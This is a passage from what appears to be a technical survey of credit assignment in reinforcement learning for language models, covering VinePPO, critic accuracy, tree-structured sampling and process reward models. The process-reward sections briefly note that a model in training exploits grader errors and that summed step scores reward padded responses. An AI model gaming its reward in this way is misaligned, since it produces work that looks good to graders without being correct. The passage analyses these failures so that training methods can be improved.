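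The elegant substitution shows why this choice matters. Its advantage is −0.25 now but would become positive if the model learned to finish the calculation. Before that happens, training may make the substitution so rare that the model seldom practises it. Crediting the step for being correct would keep it in use, but accuracy would be lower in the meantime.

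## Monte Carlo values from partial responses

The most direct way to estimate the value of a prefix is to let the model continue from it several times and average the rewards, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with such estimates and called the method VinePPO. For each response, it works as follows:

1. Split the response into $n$ reasoning steps. Let $s_1$ be the prompt and $s_k$ the prefix that ends just before step $k$.
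2. Sample $K$ continuations from each prefix, grade them and average their rewards:
$$\hat V(s_k) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_k^{(j)}.$$
3. Give every token in step $k$ the credit
$$\hat A_k = \hat V(s_{k+1}) - \hat V(s_k),$$
with the response's own reward $R$ in place of $\hat V(s_{n+1})$ for the last step.
4. Update the model on the original response with PPO's clipped objective, and discard the continuations.

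Restarting from the middle of a response only requires feeding the prefix back to the model, which recreates the original state except for the rounding differences described in the previous section.

Zhang's survey instead defines the credit as the final reward minus the estimated value before the token. This version is also right on average, but it matches PPO at $\lambda = 1$, and each token's credit includes the random variation from every later step.

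### Why the estimate is unbiased for any K

Each continuation comes from the current model, so its expected reward is $V(s_k)$ by definition. The average of $K$ such rewards is therefore an unbiased estimate of $V(s_k)$, even when $K = 1$, and adding continuations reduces its noise. The difference between two unbiased estimates is also unbiased, so $\hat A_k$ averages to the true change in value across the step. A critic can have systematic errors that sampling more responses doesn't remove.

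The policy gradient also requires that the estimate of $V(s_k)$ not depend on the step the model wrote next. VinePPO meets this condition because it samples the continuations separately from the response being scored. All tokens in a step share one credit, which is correct on average for the same reason that uniform credit is.

An error in an intermediate value estimate shifts the credits of two adjacent steps by equal and opposite amounts. If $\hat V(s_k)$ is too high by 0.1, step $k-1$ gets 0.1 too much credit and step $k$ gets 0.1 too little. These errors cancel in the sum, so the credits always add up to $R - \hat V(s_1)$, however poor the intermediate estimates are.

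The continuations are discarded, although they are ordinary samples from the model and could be used for training. Crediting the steps inside a continuation would require the values of its own intermediate prefixes, and so another round of sampling. Crediting it from its final reward alone would bring back uniform credit. Training on all continuations equally would also overweight late steps, because in a response of ten steps, ten times as many continuations pass through the tenth step as through the first. A method can correct for this, and the tree-based methods in the next section do train on such samples. Discarding the continuations also saves computation, because the model doesn't have to compute gradients for them.

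### How noisy the estimates are

With 0-or-1 rewards, the standard deviation of one value estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}}.$$

When the true value is 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 0.5 with $K = 1$ continuation, about 0.29 with $K = 3$, about 0.17 with $K = 9$ and about 0.03 with $K = 256$. When the value is 0.9, nine continuations give a standard error of 0.10. The standard error is zero when the value is 0 or 1, so the estimates tend to improve towards the end of a response, when the outcome is nearly settled.

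The credit is the difference between two estimates, so both add noise. For a step that leaves the value at 0.5, nine continuations per prefix give the credit a standard deviation of 0.24. That is large compared with the effect of most steps, which Kazemnejad and colleagues found barely change the value. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 would take 200 continuations per prefix. VinePPO with $K = 9$ therefore can't be used to tell whether a single step helped a little, but training depends only on the average over many steps.

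In the three-step example, nine continuations per prefix give the following credits. The number after ± is the standard deviation across responses that contain the step.

| What the model writes | True advantage | VinePPO, $K = 9$ | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hmm" or "Okay" | 0 | 0 ± 0.24 | 0 ± 0.5 |
| Method A | +0.4 | +0.4 ± 0.19 | +0.4 ± 0.3 |
| Method B | −0.4 | −0.4 ± 0.19 | −0.4 ± 0.3 |
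| Correct execution of A | +0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.1 | +0.5 |
| Correct execution of B | +0.9 | +0.9 ± 0.1 | +0.5 |

The opener doesn't affect the outcome but still receives random credit, about half as much as before. A thousand more choices like it, each treated as its own step, would add about 14 to the variance of the update, compared with 62.5 under uniform credit.

With too few continuations, however, VinePPO is noisier than uniform credit. At $K = 1$, the standard deviation of the credit is 0.71 for the opener and 0.58 for choosing method A. Even at $K = 3$, the credit for choosing method A is slightly noisier than under uniform credit, with a standard deviation of 0.34 against 0.30.

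### Results on MATH and GSM8K

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, on MATH and GSM8K. For every method, they sampled 8 responses to each of 64 questions per iteration. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both datasets. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, which suggests that its training generalized better to new problems. When they trained the smaller model with $K = 1$, 3 and 9, accuracy rose with $K$, as the noise calculation would predict.

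Methods that train on the same number of responses can use different amounts of computation. A continuation from a random point is on average about half as long as the full response, so VinePPO generates extra text equal to about $nK/2$ responses for each response in the update. With ten steps and nine continuations per prefix, that is 45 extra responses.

The slowdown was much smaller than this. An iteration of VinePPO took up to 2 times as long as one of PPO for the 7B model and up to 5 times as long for the 1.1B model. One likely reason is that the continuations can run in parallel and need no gradients, while PPO spends time training a critic. Because VinePPO also needed far fewer iterations, it reached PPO's best accuracy 1.51 times faster than PPO did on the 7B model and 3.0 times faster on the 1.1B model. GRPO and RLOO have no critic to train, so a speed-up over them is harder to achieve.

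Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, independently tested VinePPO on a different task, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. On small graphs, with three branches of three nodes, the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time. VinePPO then needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO, but each iteration took about five times as long. This reproduces VinePPO's gain per iteration, but they don't report whether that gain outweighed the longer iterations.

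VinePPO failed completely on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, where the model never succeeded. If every continuation fails, every estimated value is zero, and so is every credit. More continuations and about five times as much training time didn't help, but adding easier graphs to the training data did, with no change to the training algorithm.

### How far critics are from the true values

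VinePPO's advantage over PPO depends on how inaccurate PPO's critic is. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the critic's accuracy by treating the average reward of 256 continuations as the true value. From a given prefix, they sampled five candidate next steps and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than the 20% expected by chance.

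Later studies with other models also found weak critics, though they measured different things. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained critics on responses from a fixed Qwen2.5-1.5B model and tested them on about 5,000 prefixes from 1,000 mathematics problems. They compared each prediction with the average outcome of 20 continuations.

| Estimate of the prefix's value | Mean absolute error |
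|---|---|
| Average reward of the prompt's responses, as in GRPO | 0.164 |
| Critic, problems not seen in training, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.169 |
| Critic, problems not seen in training, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.161 |
| Critic, same data as in training, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.152 |

The critic's predictions were close to the average reward for the prompt, so it had learned little about individual prefixes. Some of the measured error comes from the reference, because the mean reward of 20 continuations is off by about 0.09 on average when the true value is 0.5. This error inflates all four figures but doesn't explain why the critic did no better than the group average.

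In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared critics from full PPO runs with Monte Carlo values, also from 256 continuations. The critic's mean squared error generally grew along the response, reaching about 0.15 near the end. The average of nine continuations would have a mean squared error of at most 0.028. The critic did distinguish successful from failed responses to some extent, and near the end it gave the higher value to the successful response's prefix in 78% of pairs. But in the two kinds of reasoning step that made up about 90% of the sample, changes in its predictions were almost uncorrelated with changes in the Monte Carlo values.

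Step-level credit depends on these changes. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in Qwen3-4B-Base and called it value flattening. Monte Carlo values often jumped within a response while the critic's predictions stayed nearly level or moved in the opposite direction. As training went on, the critic became better at predicting which responses would succeed, but its predictions varied less within each response.

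They propose two causes. The first is in the critic's loss. With $\lambda = 1$ and a reward only at the end, the critic has to predict the same number $R$ at every position. If $v_t$ is the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ the average prediction over the response, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The second part penalises any variation in the predictions within a response. The algebra is correct, but the penalty alone can't explain flat predictions, because the same loss, averaged over many responses, is smallest when each prediction equals the true value of its prefix. The penalty matters because most long prefixes appear only once in the critic's training data, so the critic can't average over the different outcomes that could follow them.

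The second proposed cause is that neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their text and produce similar gradients, which make the critic's predictions for them more alike. Li, Yan and colleagues also trained critics on FrozenLake, a grid game whose true values are known. With the same training set-up, the predictions were smoother and less accurate on larger grids. This supports the view that the critic has too little data for the number of states it must tell apart.

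### Training a better critic

If these errors come from how developers train critics, better training might make continuations unnecessary. Li, Yan and colleagues applied the critic's loss at only three widely spaced positions per response. Compared with ordinary PPO, this reduced the critic's squared error by 36% at 30% of the response's length, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. The trained models also became more accurate, at both 4 and 8 billion parameters. *TPPO* (2026) likewise aims to improve the critic without extra sampling.

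Liang and colleagues added two other responses to the same prompt to the critic's input, labelled correct or wrong, normally one of each. If all the other responses were wrong, they also added the reference answer. The model being trained is never given this material, which doesn't depend on the model's next token, so the critic's prediction remains a valid baseline. The critic's mean squared error near the end of the response fell from about 0.15 to 0.05, and the critic ranked 94% of pairs correctly.

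| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| GRPO | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 46.2 | 49.3 |
| PPO with the better-informed critic | 50.3 | 51.6 |

The scores are average percentages over five mathematics benchmarks. Removing the labels erased most of the gain, so the critic evidently benefits from comparing successes with failures. The method needs no extra responses, though the critic has to read longer inputs.

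These results show that the PPO critic in the VinePPO experiments was weak by later standards, although none of them includes a direct comparison with VinePPO. Even the better-informed critic is less accurate than a Monte Carlo estimate from nine continuations. Its predicted changes in value correlated only weakly with the Monte Carlo changes, at about 0.2. Noise in the reference lowers this figure somewhat, because the difference between two averages of 256 samples has a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Liang and colleagues also set $\lambda = 1$, so each token's credit was the final reward minus the critic's prediction. Their gains therefore come from a better baseline for each prefix, not from measuring each step's own contribution.

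Chen and colleagues' Numca method estimates the value of a partial response without a critic or extra continuations, by averaging the rewards of existing responses that have produced the same numbers so far. This reduced the error from 0.164 to 0.136 on mathematics problems, but did no better than the group average on science questions, where these numbers are rare.

### Long reasoning

The number of tokens VinePPO generates grows quickly with response length. If a response of 9,000 tokens, roughly R1's average on competition problems, were divided into 100 steps, nine continuations from each prefix would total about 4 million tokens, 450 times the length of the response. In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) use longer segments to reduce the number of prefixes, as the next section explains.

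In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) say VinePPO takes too much compute for long reasoning, and they use only one prefix per response. They cut each response at 90% of its reasoning, sample eight continuations from there and replace the response's reward with their average reward. The continuations are short, so this only about doubles the compute needed for sampling. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in the last tenth of the reasoning on the credit that earlier tokens get. But GRPO still gives every token in a response the same credit, so the method doesn't distinguish between steps.

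On its own, this scheme would teach the model nothing systematic about finishing its answers. The new reward depends only on the text before the cut and on separate continuations, not on how the original response ended. As the proof for uniform credit showed, credit that doesn't depend on which token was chosen produces no update for that token on average. A further rule partly corrects this. If a response has positive credit but a wrong final answer, Qian and colleagues replace it with one of its correct continuations. This favours correct endings, but the update is no longer the plain policy gradient.

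The experiments tested the method on two 30-billion-parameter reasoning models, with 16 responses per prompt. The baselines were GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and GRPO with 128. The larger baseline matches the method's number of continuations but takes about eight times as much compute per step as ordinary GRPO.

| Model and task | Before training | GRPO, 16 responses | GRPO, 128 responses | One cut, 8 continuations |
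|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, mathematics | 89.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, mathematics | 87.8 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 91.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, coding | 70.0 | 71.7 | 70.7 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, coding | 67.3 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 74.5 |

The scores are averages over three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination or two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The method reached its best score in 16 to 30 steps, compared with 30 to 45 for GRPO, which offsets some of the added computation. But Qian and colleagues picked the checkpoint from each run with the highest total score on these same benchmarks, and they give no error bars, so the gains of one or two points are uncertain.

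It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from more accurate values. On Nemotron's mathematics benchmarks, the average score was 92.9% with two continuations and 93.2% with sixteen, both about two points above GRPO. Few continuations may be enough because values that late in a response are often close to 0 or 1. Alternatively, much of the gain may come from replacing wrong endings with correct ones. Qian and colleagues observed that this replacement helps, but report no scores without it.

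The position of the cut had a larger effect. Cutting in the first quarter of the reasoning left the model worse than before training, while cutting at 50%, 75% or 90% beat GRPO. After an early cut, the average reward mostly measures how hard the prompt is, and most of the response gets credit unrelated to what the model wrote there.

Qian and colleagues also used the continuations to examine the responses that GRPO would have reinforced. When a short response to a hard problem was correct, only about 74% of the continuations from 90% of the way through it were also correct. They conclude that such responses consist mostly of low-quality reasoning. This doesn't follow, because a 74% success rate is probably much better than the model's average on a hard problem. Positive credit for the earlier tokens would then be justified, though GRPO would give them more than the value of the prefix warrants.

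## Tree-structured and segment-level sampling

VinePPO generates many continuations to estimate values, then discards them. If responses instead share an opening and branch later, the same samples can be used both to estimate values and to train the model. The average reward of the responses that pass through a branching point estimates the value of the prefix that ends there.

### A tree of eight responses

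Suppose a model writes the openings of two solutions to the same problem and completes each one four times. The completions of opening A earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and those of opening B earn 0, 0, 1 and 0. Averaging the rewards gives estimated values of 0.75 after A, 0.25 after B and 0.5 at the root, which is the prompt alone. Each segment's credit is the value at its end minus the value at its start.

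| Response | Credit for the opening | Credit for the remainder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct (three responses) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| A, wrong (one) | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| B, correct (one) | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| B, wrong (three) | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The credits along each path add up to the reward minus the root value, because the value at the branching point cancels.

Uniform credit would give the whole sum to both segments. The openings would still get the same credit on average, because the credits of all completions that share an opening average to that opening's segment-level credit, which is +0.25 for A. Only the remainders get different credit. With segment-level credit, a correct completion of A gets +0.25 instead of +0.5 because most completions of A succeed, while the one correct completion of B gets +0.75.

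These estimates are rough. Even if both openings led to success half the time, four completions of each would produce a gap at least this large in 29% of trees.

Each opening belongs to four responses, so it should count four times as much as each remainder. Counting every segment once, as λ-GRPO does, gives too much weight to later text.

The root value includes the branch that we compare with it, which shrinks the credit by the factor $(G-1)/G$, as GRPO's group mean does. With two openings, an opening's average credit is half its true advantage, and with four completions, a remainder's average credit is three quarters of its true advantage. Comparing each branch only with the others removes the shrinkage, but the credits no longer add up to the reward minus the root value.

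### Where to cut a response

Every prefix has a value, so a segment can end anywhere, even mid-sentence. But estimating a value requires sampling continuations, and estimating values at two points wastes samples if nothing important happened between them.

Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), by Guo and colleagues, has a chain form for short responses and a tree form for long ones. The chain form works like VinePPO but places segment boundaries differently. It marks every token that the model gave a probability below 0.9 as a cutpoint, ends a segment after every five cutpoints, and samples nine continuations at each boundary. Cutpoints often coincide with mistakes. For example, in one response the model had to work out the price of 24 maple trees but used the number of pine trees, 600, and the digit 6 was a cutpoint.

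Guo and colleagues tested the chain form on GSM8K with RhoMath 1.1B. Dividing responses by cutpoints gave higher accuracy than dividing them at line breaks or after a fixed number of tokens, even with the smallest sampling budget. Segments of two cutpoints did slightly better than segments of five, and segments of 100 did much worse. On MATH, with DeepSeekMath 7B, the method used far fewer segments than VinePPO and performed about as well.

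SPO also restricts the update to the cutpoint tokens. This restriction accounts for much of its lead over GRPO on GSM8K:

| Method | Update on all tokens | Update on cutpoint tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| SPO, chain form | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The headline gain of 11 points is the difference between the top left and bottom right cells. Segment credit adds 9.3 points when both methods update on all tokens, but only 3.1 when both use the restriction.

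### Trees for mathematical reasoning

The tree form of SPO samples six first segments, continues each with six second segments, and then samples six completions from each of those, for 216 responses per question. On MATH, the first two segments have 600 tokens each and the last runs to the end of the response. Each segment's credit is its value minus the average value of its siblings, the segments that continue the same prefix. If that average includes the segment itself, it equals the parent's value, so the credit is also the segment's value minus its parent's.

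Training on 216 responses to one question at once could make the model overfit to that question. Guo and colleagues therefore spread the responses over eight iterations and mix them with responses to other questions, though this means training on slightly stale samples.

If every response reached the 2,048-token limit, generating the tree would take about 208,000 tokens, compared with 442,000 for 216 separate responses. With a 4,096-token limit, the saving falls from about half to about a quarter. The last segment can then be almost 2,900 tokens long, and all its tokens still get the same credit.

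Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with limits of 2,048 and then 4,096 tokens, and evaluated it on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Length limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO, tree form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4K tokens | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32K tokens | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

SPO's advantage over GRPO almost disappears when the model has enough tokens to finish, so SPO seems mainly to have trained it to reach the answer in fewer tokens. That is useful, but the comparison doesn't show that segment credit was the cause, because SPO again updated only on low-probability tokens while GRPO updated on all of them.

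*TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar tree with eight branches at each of three levels and up to 384 tokens per segment. It drops sibling groups whose values differ by 0.1 or less, and divides the credits in the remaining groups by $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean value. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ for 0-or-1 rewards, so TreeRPO's scaling differs from GRPO's, although the paper presents it as the same. If one of eight final segments succeeds, it gets a credit of 8 under TreeRPO and about 2.6 under GRPO.

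After training on MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 35.5% over four benchmarks, 2.9 points more than with GRPO, and its responses were 18.1% shorter. GRPO sampled only eight responses per question, while a full tree has 584 segments, about 24 times as much text as eight responses of the maximum length. Many branches end early, so the real ratio was probably lower, but Yang and colleagues report no comparison at equal generation compute.

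*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) branches where the model is uncertain instead of at fixed intervals. It starts with six complete responses per prompt, picks the two most uncertain tokens in each, and generates two new endings from each of these points. This gives 30 responses using roughly as many tokens as 16 separate ones. Common branching points include "Since", "But" and "wait". In a test on 500 competition problems, this method produced at least one correct response for 56.9% of problems, compared with 54.8% for random branching and 52.4% for 16 separate responses. It used 12% more tokens than the separate responses.

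TreeRL adds two credits for each segment: its value minus the root's value, and its value minus its parent's value. Both give the right update on average. GRPO's uniform credits already average to the first on tokens that several responses share, so only the second changes how credit is divided along a response. Hou and colleagues tested the parts separately on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaging scores over five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

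| Samples used for training | Credit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 separate responses | Uniform | 41.6 |
| All 30 tree responses | Against root and parent | 44.5 |
| All 30 tree responses | Against root only | 43.2 |
| 16 of the 30 tree responses | Against root and parent | 41.3 |

Comparing with the parent added 1.3 points. With only 16 tree responses, the method did no better than ordinary training, so most of the gain seems to come from training on more responses. The full method also gained 2.1 points on a 9-billion-parameter model and 1.3 on a distilled reasoning model.

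TreeRL divides the credit of a shared segment by the square root of the number of responses that contain it. The segment appears once in each of those responses, so it still counts more than a final segment, but less than the policy gradient requires. SPO's tree form and TreeRPO go further and count each segment once. Removing the division lowered TreeRL's average score by 1.9 points, which suggests that extra weight on later text can help in practice. Hou and colleagues suggest that the division prevents overfitting to the repeated text.

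### Credit for an agent's turns

An agent that searches the web or uses tools works in turns, each with reasoning, an action and a result from the environment. The end of a turn is a natural place to branch, and sharing earlier turns across branches also reduces the number of paid tool calls.

Tree-GRPO, the method in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025), starts with a few complete runs, picks turns in them at random and generates new endings from those turns. A new ending requires half as much generation as a complete run on average, so two initial runs with two new endings each provide six runs with the generation normally needed for four.

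Tree-GRPO assigns the same credit throughout a run. This credit is the sum of two GRPO advantages, one comparing the run with the others in its tree and the other comparing it with all runs for the same prompt. Differences between turns arise only when the updates from different runs are added together. The within-tree advantages sum to zero over each tree, so they would leave the shared opening unchanged if Tree-GRPO didn't also divide by length.

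Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions that require several searches. Their table gives average accuracy on four datasets. The results shown here are for the best tree shape they tried at each budget.

| Budget, in complete runs per prompt | Separate runs | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

At budgets of 4 and 8, using the tree only to get more runs, with ordinary GRPO credit, added 2 points, and the within-tree comparison added another 3. Credit therefore mattered more here than the number of samples, unlike in TreeRL. But with only three runs per tree, training on the within-tree comparison alone collapsed. At a budget of 4, the gain over GRPO was 1.4 points on a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.5 on a 14-billion-parameter one. The gain was smaller on single-search questions because those runs usually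 have only two turns.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that compares individual turns without generating extra samples. GiGPO samples eight runs of the same task and finds environment states that occur more than once, such as the same room or web page. It compares the actions taken in each repeated state by their discounted return, in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives. It then adds the result to the run's ordinary GRPO advantage to get the final credit.

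For example, suppose an agent on a search results page clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it for a reward of 1. In another run, it clicks "next page" and never finds the item. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the returns from this page are 0.86 for clicking the wrong item, 0.95 for clicking the right one and 0 for clicking "next page". Subtracting their mean gives credits of +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. The ranking is sensible, but the wrong click still gets positive credit. Without discounting, the two clicks in the successful run would get the same credit.

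Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The scores are success rates averaged over three random seeds. GiGPO has versions with and without division by the standard deviation, and the table gives the range of their scores.

| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8 | 86.1–86.7 |
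| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.2–90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 56.8 | 65.0–67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 66.1 | 72.8–75.2 |

These gains are large, and the extra calculations took only 0.54 seconds of a training iteration of about 363 seconds, or 0.15% (the paper's figure of 0.002% seems to be a mistake). However, the gains depend on states recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the step-level groups contained at least two actions, partly because an untrained agent often returns to the same states. If no state ever recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

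Two runs can also reach the same page with different histories, which the agent may remember and act on. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that the difference in histories may bias the estimated advantages and gives more weight to comparisons between runs with similar histories. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares steps only when their most recent observations match exactly. It does this for several lengths of history and combines the results.

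The mismatch makes each action's credit less accurate, but it need not bias the average update. The returns of *other* runs don't depend on the action being credited, so subtracting their mean adds no bias even if their histories differ. Bias can arise when the same run visits a state twice, because the return from the second visit may depend on the action taken on the first.

### What branching costs

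**Correlated samples.** Responses with the same opening tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information about the prompt than separate responses do. Suppose the two kinds of opening in the eight-response tree are equally likely and have true values of 0.75 and 0.25. The tree's estimate of the root value then has a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 0.18 for eight separate responses. This makes it about as accurate as an estimate from 4.6 separate responses. If the branching point is halfway through, the tree requires generating as much text as five separate responses. It therefore saves nothing when estimating the root value, but it also gives an estimate for each opening.

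Tree sampling produces less variety than sampling separate responses. Half of these trees contain two openings of the same kind, so they provide no comparison between A and B. Eight separate responses would miss one kind less than 1% of the time. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that using fewer trees with more branches narrows exploration. In SPO's experiments on GSM8K, trees with four, six and eight branches per level performed similarly for the same training time. The smaller trees did better early on, perhaps because they covered more questions, but the larger ones overtook them later.

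TreeRL's choice of branching points can bias its value estimates. It measures uncertainty by the negative log-probability of the sampled token, so it tends to branch where an unlikely token was sampled. Suppose that after some prefix, a common token with probability 0.95 leads to success 80% of the time, and a rare one with probability 0.05 leads to success 20% of the time. The value of the prefix is 0.77. If TreeRL branches only when the rare token was sampled, and draws two new endings from the prefix, the expected success rate across the three responses is $(0.2 + 0.77 + 0.77)/3 = 0.58$. A rule that depended only on the prefix would avoid this error. SPO's cutpoints also depend on the sampled tokens, but its chain form estimates each value from fresh continuations alone, so these estimates remain unbiased.

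Trees are harder to batch than separate responses. Text-generation software is fastest when it can write many complete responses in parallel, but a tree has to wait for one round of text before it can branch. Hou and colleagues found that even with a single round of branching, sampling took about twice as long as it did for separate responses with a similar number of tokens. Yang and colleagues' implementation didn't reuse stored computation for shared prefixes. TreePO, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, reuses this computation across branches.

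A tree, like a group in GRPO, produces no gradient when its responses all succeed or all fail. *CATPO* (2026) gives more weight to informative trees and uses written critiques to repair uninformative ones. *TRACE* (2026) keeps the credit rules of TreeRPO and Tree-GRPO and changes only which prompts and prefixes get additional samples.

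## Rewards for individual steps from process reward models

VinePPO and the tree methods score a step by sampling more continuations. A process reward model instead reads the prompt and the response so far and outputs a score for the latest step. Once trained, it can score a response in little more than one pass over the text. But its scores can be wrong, and reinforcement learning tends to find text that scores highly, whether or not the score is correct.

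### Three sources of step scores

**Human labels.** Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people judge individual steps. Lightman and colleagues' labels, known as PRM800K, are still used. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one that outputs a single score, and trained the model on PRM800K to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. Such a score estimates whether a step is correct, not the expected final reward after that step (its value).

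**Monte Carlo labels.** Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, replaces them with Monte Carlo estimates of the value after each step, made by sampling continuations from that point. A process reward model then learns to predict these estimates. Because the estimates measure the success of the model that wrote the continuations, a fixed process reward model keeps predicting the success of an older model as training goes on.

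**Scores implied by an outcome model.** PRIME, by Cui and colleagues (2025), needs no step labels. It trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ alongside a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and scores a complete response by

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains, PRIME updates $\pi_\phi$ on each new batch so that this total predicts whether the response is correct. Each term of the sum then serves as the score of one token.

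To see what these terms mean, let $q_t$ be the sum up to and including token $t$. If the reference model writes the rest of the response, the ratio $\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the remaining text averages 1, because multiplying it by the reference model's probabilities leaves those of $\pi_\phi$, which add up to 1. Therefore

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{\,r_\phi(y)/\beta} \mid s_{t+1}\right].$$

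So $q_t$ is a kind of average of the scores that the reference model's continuations would get, weighted towards the high ones. A token's score is the change in this average. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) presents the underlying result, and reports that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data did not improve performance further.

Process reward models were first useful for choosing among finished answers. When Cheng and colleagues' model picked from 1,024 answers to each MATH problem, 62.6% of its picks were correct, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. Gains in reinforcement learning were much smaller. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work gained only 1% to 2% over outcome rewards. This is probably because a model in training adapts to the grader's errors, while a fixed set of answers doesn't.

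### Sums, differences and minimums

Step scores can be used in the update in several ways, and some of them change what the model is trained to do. Suppose a grader scores each step between 0 and 1. One response solves a problem in two steps. Another gives the same solution but adds four harmless restatements. A third makes a mistake in its third step and reaches a wrong answer.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Sum of logarithms | Average | Last score minus 0.5 | Minimum |
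|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, correct | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.21 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.9 |
| Padded, correct | 0.9 six times | 5.4 | −0.63 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.9 |
| Mistake, wrong answer | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.8 | −2.03 | 0.76 | +0.4 | 0.2 |

Adding positive step scores rewards every extra step. The wrong response totals 3.8 and the direct solution only 2.8, even with an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead scores each step by the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. These logarithms are never positive, so adding them favours short responses.

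Averaging step scores removes the direct reward for length, but a model can still reduce the effect of a bad step by adding easy good ones. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method, by Zou and colleagues, that mixes the average step score with the correctness reward and assigns the result to the response's last token. Under GRPO, every token in the response then gets the same credit, so the step scores change which responses training reinforces but don't separate good steps from bad ones within a response.

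A safer approach rewards changes in a score. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any fixed score of a prefix, called a potential, and add the reward $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ at each step. Over a complete response, the intermediate scores cancel, as the values did in the sum of advantages, and the added rewards sum to $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(s_1)$.

In the table, the prompt scores 0.5 and all three responses end on 0.9, so each gets +0.4 in total. If we set the potential of every finished response to zero, the additional rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_1)$, which is the same for all responses to a prompt, so they can't change which responses are best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for a more general setting, and the technique is known as potential-based shaping.

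If a token's credit includes all later rewards, the same cancellation reduces it to $R - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline. By the unbiasedness proof, the average update doesn't change, however inaccurate $\Phi$ is. A good potential only makes the update less noisy, as a critic does in PPO at $\lambda = 1$.

This guarantee requires that the potential of a finished response not depend on what the model wrote, and that each token's credit include the later differences. If a step's credit contains only its own difference, $\Phi(s_t)$ drops out of the average update because it is already fixed when the model chooses the step. The update then rewards the step by $\Phi(s_{t+1})$, which depends on how highly the grader scores the new prefix. This is the right update if $\Phi$ is the value under the current model, because the difference is then the true advantage. Any other potential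 generally changes the objective.

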